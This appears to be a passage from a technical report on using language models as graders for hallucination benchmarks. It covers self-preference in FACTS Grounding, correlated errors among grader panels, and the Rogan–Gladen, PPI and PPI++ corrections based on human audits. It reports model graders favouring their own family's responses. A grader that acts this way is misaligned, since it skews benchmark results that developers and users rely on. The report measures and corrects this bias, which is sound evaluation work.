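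To see how this affects grading, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This is factual grading without an independent reference. Suppose a grader and a tested model give these results on 100 questions:

| | Grader's own answer is right | Grader's own answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model is right | 55 | 5 |
| Tested model is wrong | 25 | 15 |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, and the grader passes only answers that match its own. The grader passes the 55 answers that both models get right and rejects five correct answers because its own answers to those questions are wrong. Both models are wrong on another 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer to nine of these, the grader passes 64 answers in total, and the measured error rate is 36% instead of 40%. If they match on 12, perhaps because the models are related,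 the measured rate is 33%. If they match on five, the wrongly passed answers offset the wrongly rejected ones, and the measured rate is 40%.

In the experiment, graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a grader can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Telling a grader to work out its own answer first can have a similar drawback. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) warns that a grader confident in a wrong answer will penalise correct ones.

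### The three graders in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding is one of the few hallucination benchmarks designed with family preference in mind. The original version averaged scores from three graders: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) explains that the mix was meant to offset any tendency of graders to score their own family higher. Google's models were also on the leaderboard.

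Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, report that graders scored their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. That comparison alone doesn't rule out a difference in quality. But they also published every grader's scores, so the interaction test is possible. The table gives the share of responses that each grader considered ungrounded, averaged over the public and private halves of the benchmark and before the check for evasive responses:

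| Grader | Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses | GPT-4o's responses | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.0% | 12.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 25.4% | 26.2% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.5% | 21.7% | 15.1% |

On average, the graders flagged 17.1% of their own responses and 19.1% of the other models'. Both averages weight every grader and every tested model equally, so differences in strictness and quality cancel out, leaving an effect of 2.0 points in favour of their own models. Differences in strictness are much larger, with GPT-4o's flag rate about 15 points higher than Gemini's. GPT-4o flagged its own responses more often than either of the other graders flagged them, but it was strict with every model.

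The interaction is −1.9 points for Gemini and GPT-4o, −3.0 for Gemini and Claude, and −7.2 for GPT-4o and Claude. Only the GPT-4o and Claude result is consistent across the benchmark's two halves, at −7.5 on the public prompts and −6.9 on the private ones. For Gemini and GPT-4o, the interaction is +0.8 on the public prompts and −4.5 on the private ones, so the −1.9 average may be mostly noise.

Whether GPT-4o or Claude scores better depends on the grader. GPT-4o graded itself ahead by about half a point, while Claude graded itself ahead by almost seven points. Gemini, the outside grader, put Claude ahead by one point. Without human labels for these responses, it's impossible to say how much of Claude's lead under its own grading is favouritism.

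Jacovi and colleagues did compare the graders with human labels on about 400 other responses, of which people judged roughly one in seven ungrounded. They tried seven prompts with each grader and kept the best. The results below use this report's definitions, since the paper counts an accurate response as the positive outcome:

| Grader | Ungrounded responses missed | Sound responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
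| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

If the true rate were one in seven, or 14%, these errors would produce measured rates of about 11% with Gemini as the grader, 18% with Claude and 24% with GPT-4o, for an average of about 18%. The errors are for all tested models combined, so we can't tell from them whether a grader missed more hallucinations in its own responses.

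The prompt mattered even more than the grader. With a prompt based on SimpleQA's template, all three graders missed at least 89% of the ungrounded responses.

### What the December 2025 suite changed

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues made FACTS Grounding part of a suite of four benchmarks. They kept its prompts but replaced its three graders with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, the two that performed best against human labels with the revised prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse in that test, and the published comparison includes no newer Claude model.

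Averaging divides family preference by the number of graders but doesn't remove it. If each grader's flag rate were four percentage points lower for its own family's responses, the original panel would have given Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models the same advantage of 1.3 points. With the new pair, Google and OpenAI models would gain two points and Anthropic and xAI models nothing. That is too small to explain the gap between GPT-5's score of 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5's 62.1%, but it could change the order of models that are closer together.

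Two other parts of the suite each use a single Google grader and a reference answer. FACTS Search, which tests models with web search, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash. FACTS Parametric, which tests factual recall, averages three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging reduces random variation but does not change family preference.

Cheng and colleagues compared the single FACTS Parametric grader with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. Both gave the same rankings, and they chose the single grader for simplicity. Matching rankings don't rule out family preference, because a few points of favouritism would probably not change the order at the top of this benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 76% of questions answered correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 63%.

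### Does a reference answer help?

Giving the grader a reference to check answers against should reduce both self-preference and the effect of shared mistakes, because the grader needs little knowledge of its own and doesn't have to decide which of two answers is better written.

The results for short answers fit this reasoning. In a study by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo marked 10% of its own trivia answers incorrect, while the human marker marked 8.5% incorrect. Chauhan and colleagues found no sign that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured its own answers. Detailed guidance may also limit favouritism when graders judge longer responses. When Tamber and colleagues gave three graders human-annotated examples for each document, the graders flagged their own responses about as often as each other's (13.4% and 13.8%).

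A reference helps less when an answer contains details the reference doesn't cover, because the grader must rely on its own knowledge for them. Under Valjakka and colleagues' factual-correctness prompt, the interaction between Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B was −12 points, although Llama graded Mistral-7B's answers even more leniently than its own.

A grader's own knowledge can also interfere when it has a reference answer, a problem that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines in question answering. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models that process both images and text favoured their own outputs with or without references. Those models were giving scores, which leaves more room for preference than checking a name against an answer key.

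### What a mixed panel cannot fix

Using graders from several developers doesn't make their mistakes independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine graders on 1,000 items with known labels. Its estimate of how many independent graders the panel was worth comes from this formula, where k is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number of graders = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

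Nine graders with an error correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items, so no voting method can correct those items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less correlation on a preference task, where ten graders were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or the prompt style didn't eliminate the shared errors. Using a different type of program may not eliminate them either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, a separate class of grader, tended to make the same mistakes.

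A panel's average is also wrong if its members err in the same direction. In the human-labelled test from the first section, GPT-5 flagged 36% of responses, while people flagged 21%. The published results imply 23% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the new FACTS Grounding panel averaged about 30%. Adding GPT-5 made the panel more balanced between developers but moved the measured rate further from the human rate.

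A panel of graders also cannot correct a wrong reference answer. For FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the reference answers using web search, and three people checked each one. If a mistake got through, a Gemini model being tested might be more likely than other models to repeat it, and every grader that followed the reference would mark it correct.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of grader and tested model against known answers. For a panel, this means people label a sample of each tested model's answers, because a single sample that pools all the models can't show whether the panel misses more of one model's hallucinations than another's.

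## How can a reported rate be corrected for grader error?

An evaluator can audit a sample of the tested model's answers by having people label them, then use the labels to estimate the hallucination rate people would have found across all the answers. One way is to estimate the grader's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) and solve for the true rate. Another is prediction-powered inference, which measures how far off the grader is on average in the sample and adjusts the reported rate by that amount.

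### Solving for the true rate

Rearranging the identity from the first section gives:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

On average, the lowest rate the grader would report is the FPR, and the highest is 1 − FNR. The formula calculates how far the measured rate is above the lowest rate, as a fraction of the range between the two. In the first section's example, the range runs from 8% to 90%, which is 82 points. The measured rate of 16.2% is 8.2 points above the lowest rate, so the true rate is 8.2/82, or 10%.

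Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues applied it to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers estimated the win rates of six models. They used a random 10% of the human votes to measure the judge's errors and the other 90% to check the results. Across 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average error for all six models. The 95% confidence intervals were reliable but 18 to 27 points wide.

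### When the formula fails

The formula has no solution if the FPR and FNR add up to 1, because the grader then flags sound and hallucinated answers equally often. When the sum is close to 1, the denominator is small and magnifies any error in the measured rate. A one-point error changes the result by 1.2 points with a denominator of 0.82, but by ten points with a denominator of 0.1.

The formula can also give an impossible rate. If a grader's estimated FPR is 8% and the measured rate is 5%, the corrected rate is −3.7%. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at zero, which is reasonable, but a clearly negative result suggests that the estimated FPR is too high for these answers.

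When hallucinations are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on a few false positives in the audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, an FPR of 3.2%. With only three errors, the real FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 had called 10% of a large set similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%, but across that FPR range it could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The paper includes this uncertainty in its confidence intervals and notes that the correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs it was applied to.

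A measured rate of zero is uninformative if the grader misses most problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored transaction agents and, in one test, reported no problems. That result could come from a flawless agent or from a judge that missed everything. The paper also estimates that if such a judge reported a rate of 10%, the true rate could be three to six times as high. It presents this only as an illustration, because the judge's error rate is a share of problem types, while the reported rate is a share of conversation turns. Using a per-claim FNR to correct a per-response hallucination rate would create the same mismatch.

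### Errors that reverse a ranking

Suppose a grader misses 10% of hallucinations from both model A and model B, but wrongly flags 8% of A's sound answers and only 2% of B's:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Hallucinations flagged, as a share of all answers | 9.0% | 12.6% |
| Sound answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| Measured rate | 16.2% | 14.3% |
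| Corrected with the model's own FPR | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Corrected with a shared FPR of 5% | 13.2% | 11.0% |

A hallucinates less than B but has the higher measured rate. Correcting each model with its own error rates restores the right order:

A: (16.2% − 8%) / (1 − 0.08 − 0.10) = 10.0%

B: (14.3% − 2%) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.10) = 14.0%

A single audit that pooled both models' answers would give an FPR of about 5%. Correcting both models' rates with that FPR leaves the models in the wrong order and widens the gap from 1.9 points to 2.2. A shared correction cannot change the order, because it subtracts the same number from both rates and divides both by the same number.

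A grader's real error rates can differ even more between tested models. With Valjakka and colleagues' faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini had a false positive rate of 37% on Gemma-2-9B's answers, 42% on Llama-3-8B's and 80% on Mistral-7B's.

Their data also show what a pooled correction does to real grades. Llama-3-8B, the lenient grader that reversed the annotator's ranking under the factual-correctness prompt, is a good test case. Pooling its errors over all 900 answers gives an FPR of 5.2% and an FNR of 64.8%. The corrected rates would be:

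| Tested model | Human annotator | Measured | Corrected with pooled errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 22.3% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 20.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 12.7% | 24.9% |

The average across the three models is now right, but their order is still reversed, and Mistral-7B's apparent lead over Gemma-2-9B has grown from 10 points to 32.

### Prediction-powered inference

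Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced for scientific data in general, doesn't need separate error rates. People label a random sample of the tested model's answers, and the average difference between their labels and the grader's becomes the correction:

corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers + (human rate in the audit − grader's rate in the audit)

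Suppose a grader flags 3,240 of a model's 20,000 answers, or 16.2%. People then label 500 of them at random:

| | Humans: hallucinated | Humans: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 49 | 36 | 85 |
| Grader passes | 5 | 410 | 415 |
| Total | 54 | 446 | 500 |

The human rate in the audit is 10.8% and the grader's is 17.0%, so the correction is −6.2 points and the corrected rate is 10.0%.

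To find the confidence interval, score each audited answer as the human label minus the grader's. The five missed hallucinations score +1, the 36 false flags score −1 and the other 459 answers score 0. These scores have a variance of 0.078. The grader's rate on all answers adds a little more uncertainty:

variance = 0.078 / 500 + (0.162 × 0.838) / 20,000 = 0.000156 + 0.000007 = 0.000163

The square root is 1.28 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 7.5% to 12.5%. This treats the two parts as independent, which is approximately true when the audit is a small share of the answers. Without correction, the interval around the grader's 16.2% would be 15.7% to 16.7%, which is much narrower but centred on the wrong number.

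The human labels alone would have given 10.8% with a margin of 2.7 points, so the 20,000 automated grades have barely improved the precision. A refinement called PPI++ uses them better by giving them a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate in the audit + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate in the audit)

Ordinary PPI sets λ to 1, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. For yes-or-no labels, the best λ is approximately the share of flagged answers that people call hallucinated minus the corresponding share of passed answers. Here λ is 57.6% − 1.2%, or 0.56, which gives a corrected rate of 10.3% with a margin of 2.0 points. Applying the two shares to all the answers gives the same rate: 16.2% × 57.6% + 83.8% × 1.2% = 10.3%.

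*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as possible without further assumptions about the data.

### What happens when an audit is reused

Rogan–Gladen does have one advantage, which is that it stays accurate when the true rate changes, as long as the grader's FPR and FNR do not. Suppose an evaluator audits a model with a true rate of 10% and finds that the grader overstates it by 6.2 points. If the true rate on a new set of answers is 30% and the grader's FPR and FNR are still 8% and 10%, the measured rate will be 32.6%. Subtracting 6.2 points gives 26.4%, which is too low, while Rogan–Gladen gives 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, since evaluators often reuse one labelled set for later tests.

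This works only if the FPR and FNR stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested that assumption by comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths and biology questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
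| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grades | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate audits | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put Qwen clearly ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the difference, and its interval doesn't contain the true value.

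The maths results show that error rates can be unsafe to share between models even when an audit finds no significant difference between them. The denominators for the two models were 0.40 and 0.52, a gap that could be due to chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were almost tied. The paper also cites an objection from veterinary statistics that a corrected estimate can be further from the truth on average than the raw one, because the correction adds its own uncertainty.

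### How many answers should people check?

If the grader made errors in the same proportions as in the 500-answer example, the margins of error in percentage points would be:

| Answers audited | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.1 | ±6.5 | ±5.5 | ±4.5 |
| 500 | ±2.7 | ±3.0 | ±2.5 | ±2.0 |
| 2,000 | ±1.4 | ±1.6 | ±1.3 | ±1.0 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many human labels. More automated grades can't replace these labels, because most of the uncertainty comes from the audit. Grading 200,000 answers instead of 20,000 would narrow the PPI margin for a 500-answer audit only from 2.50 points to 2.46.

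The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human evaluation with the same number of labels. On AlpacaEval, another set of pairwise comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but this case is unusually favourable. The judge has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30%, and its measured accuracy of 30% corresponds to a true accuracy of zero, so about half of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. With a measured accuracy of 50%, their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide for the same 200 labels.

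Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels a PPI++ estimate is worth:

effective labels = audited answers / (1 − ρ² × (1 − audited answers / all answers))

Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the human labels. In the 500-answer example, ρ² is 0.47, so the audit is about as precise as one with 917 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

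Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, such as each tested model, and sets an absolute minimum of 15. These limits are meant to keep statistical tests reliable in small studies, but are far too low for measuring a hallucination rate precisely. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, a sample of 30 contains about three hallucinations, and the margin of error would be about eight points. In a sample this small, the grader and the annotators may also agree on every answer, in which case PPI treats the grader as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers to the audit, one missed hallucination and one false flag, so that the calculation includes some uncertainty.

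The grader can make ordinary PPI less precise than human labels alone. If the true rate in the example were 5% instead of 10%, with the same FPR and FNR, a 500-answer audit would have a margin of 2.5 points with PPI and 1.9 without the grader. In a similar case in the original PPI paper, with a poor prediction model, PPI needed 40 labels to detect an effect, while the standard method without predictions needed 35. PPI++ should avoid this by reducing λ, but *No Free Lunch* (2025) questions the claim that it "always" does at least as well as human labels alone. λ is also uncertain when the audit is small.

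Correction can be necessary even when a grader agrees closely with human labels. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human labels, but about 37% of tests on its uncorrected grades found a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%.

### Which answers should people check?

PPI requires a random sample. If people audit only the flagged answers, they find the false flags but none of the missed hallucinations. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, experts reviewed 606 flagged instances. They confirmed 284 as hallucinations and attributed 235 to errors by the automated verifier. The rest involved different sources or different versions of the guidelines. Researchers can use these figures to correct the rate downwards, but not to estimate how many hallucinations were in the answers that passed.

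An evaluator can still check more of one group than the other, as long as the calculation adjusts for it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) set quotas for each of the judge's verdicts. The raters didn't know which verdict the judge had given. The paper then weighted the human results by how common each verdict was overall, as in the calculation 16.2% × 57.6% + 83.8% × 1.2% above. Quotas let an evaluator include enough flagged answers even when the grader flags very few.

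The audit must also exclude any answers used to improve the grading prompt. *PRISM* (2026) compared a hallucination judge with human labels and found a kappa of 0.441. After a prompt revision, kappa rose to 0.705, apparently on the same labels. The new prompt may well be better, but some of the improvement could come from fitting it to those examples. Arawjo warns that adjusting the prompt after reading even a few disagreements makes the correction underestimate the grader's errors.

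### What a report must disclose

Each of these calculations needs information that a single percentage doesn't provide:

| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The grader's exact version and settings | Error rates measured for one version may not apply to another |
| The full grading prompt, with its examples | It defines what counts as a hallucination and lets others repeat the grading |
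| The number of answers in every grade category | Readers can recalculate the rate with partial answers or abstentions counted differently |
| The audit counts for each tested model | Readers can correct each model's rate separately |
| How the audited answers were chosen and labelled | The correction depends on random sampling or known weights |
| Every raw answer with its grade and any human label | Others can apply a new grader or definition to the same answers |

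For yes-or-no grades, the audit counts are the four numbers in the 2 × 2 table. A reader can use them and the overall measured rate to reproduce every corrected rate and interval in the 500-answer example.

Arawjo's checklist includes the grader's version, prompt and settings, the sampling method, the human raters and the effective number of labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds the grader's two error rates with confidence intervals and, for comparisons, a measure of how much the grader's accuracy differs between the tested models. Neither checklist includes the raw answers, which others need to find mistakes that the original evaluators didn't look for. The maintainers of a benchmark with secret questions can't publish the raw answers, but they could let an outside auditor inspect them.

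### The cost, and the case against heavy auditing

Human labels cost far more than automated ones. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or four cents each. The annotators for *RAGTruth* (2024), a set of labelled hallucinations, earned $25 an hour, and two of them checked each response. If each check took five minutes, auditing 500 answers this way would cost about $2,100 per tested model, or nearly $17,000 for eight models. Long answers with citations would cost much more to check. In the HalluHard study, checking ten responses took around ten hours, so 500 would take about 500 hours.

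Many comparisons don't need that much precision. Suppose a grader's FPR and FNR are both below 10% for each of two models, and their measured rates are 10% and 40%. The first model's true rate can't be above about 11%, and the second's can't be below about 33%, so, sampling error aside, the first model's rate is lower. The audit only has to be large enough to show that the grader's error rates are below 10% for both models. Comparing models with similar rates takes many more labels, about 1,000 per model to distinguish rates two points apart with the error pattern from the example. Having people label both models' answers to the same questions can reduce that number, because neither model then has a harder set of questions.

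More labels also don't correct mistakes that annotators share. The two *RAGTruth* annotators disagreed on 8.2% of responses, nearly as large as the hallucination rate in the example. Once the labeled sample reaches a certain size, having a second person check each answer may be better than adding more answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calculates when auditing is worth its cost, but it simulated the audits on multiple-choice questions and didn't fully model errors in the human labels. It describes its break-even points as guidance rather than guarantees.

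Part of the cost is a one-time expense, because an evaluator who changes graders can run the new one on the answers that people have already labelled. But each new model tested needs its own audit, at least until the evaluator has evidence that the grader makes similar errors on that model's answers.

An evaluator could start with a small audit of every model and add labels only for models whose measured rates are close. But ordinary confidence intervals assume that the sample size was fixed in advance, and someone who keeps adding labels until a difference looks significant will find too many false differences. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on prediction-powered inference (PPI) for AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling plan. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*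 (2026), one of the newer alternatives, offers intervals designed to stay valid whenever the evaluator stops, even if earlier results determine which answers people check next.
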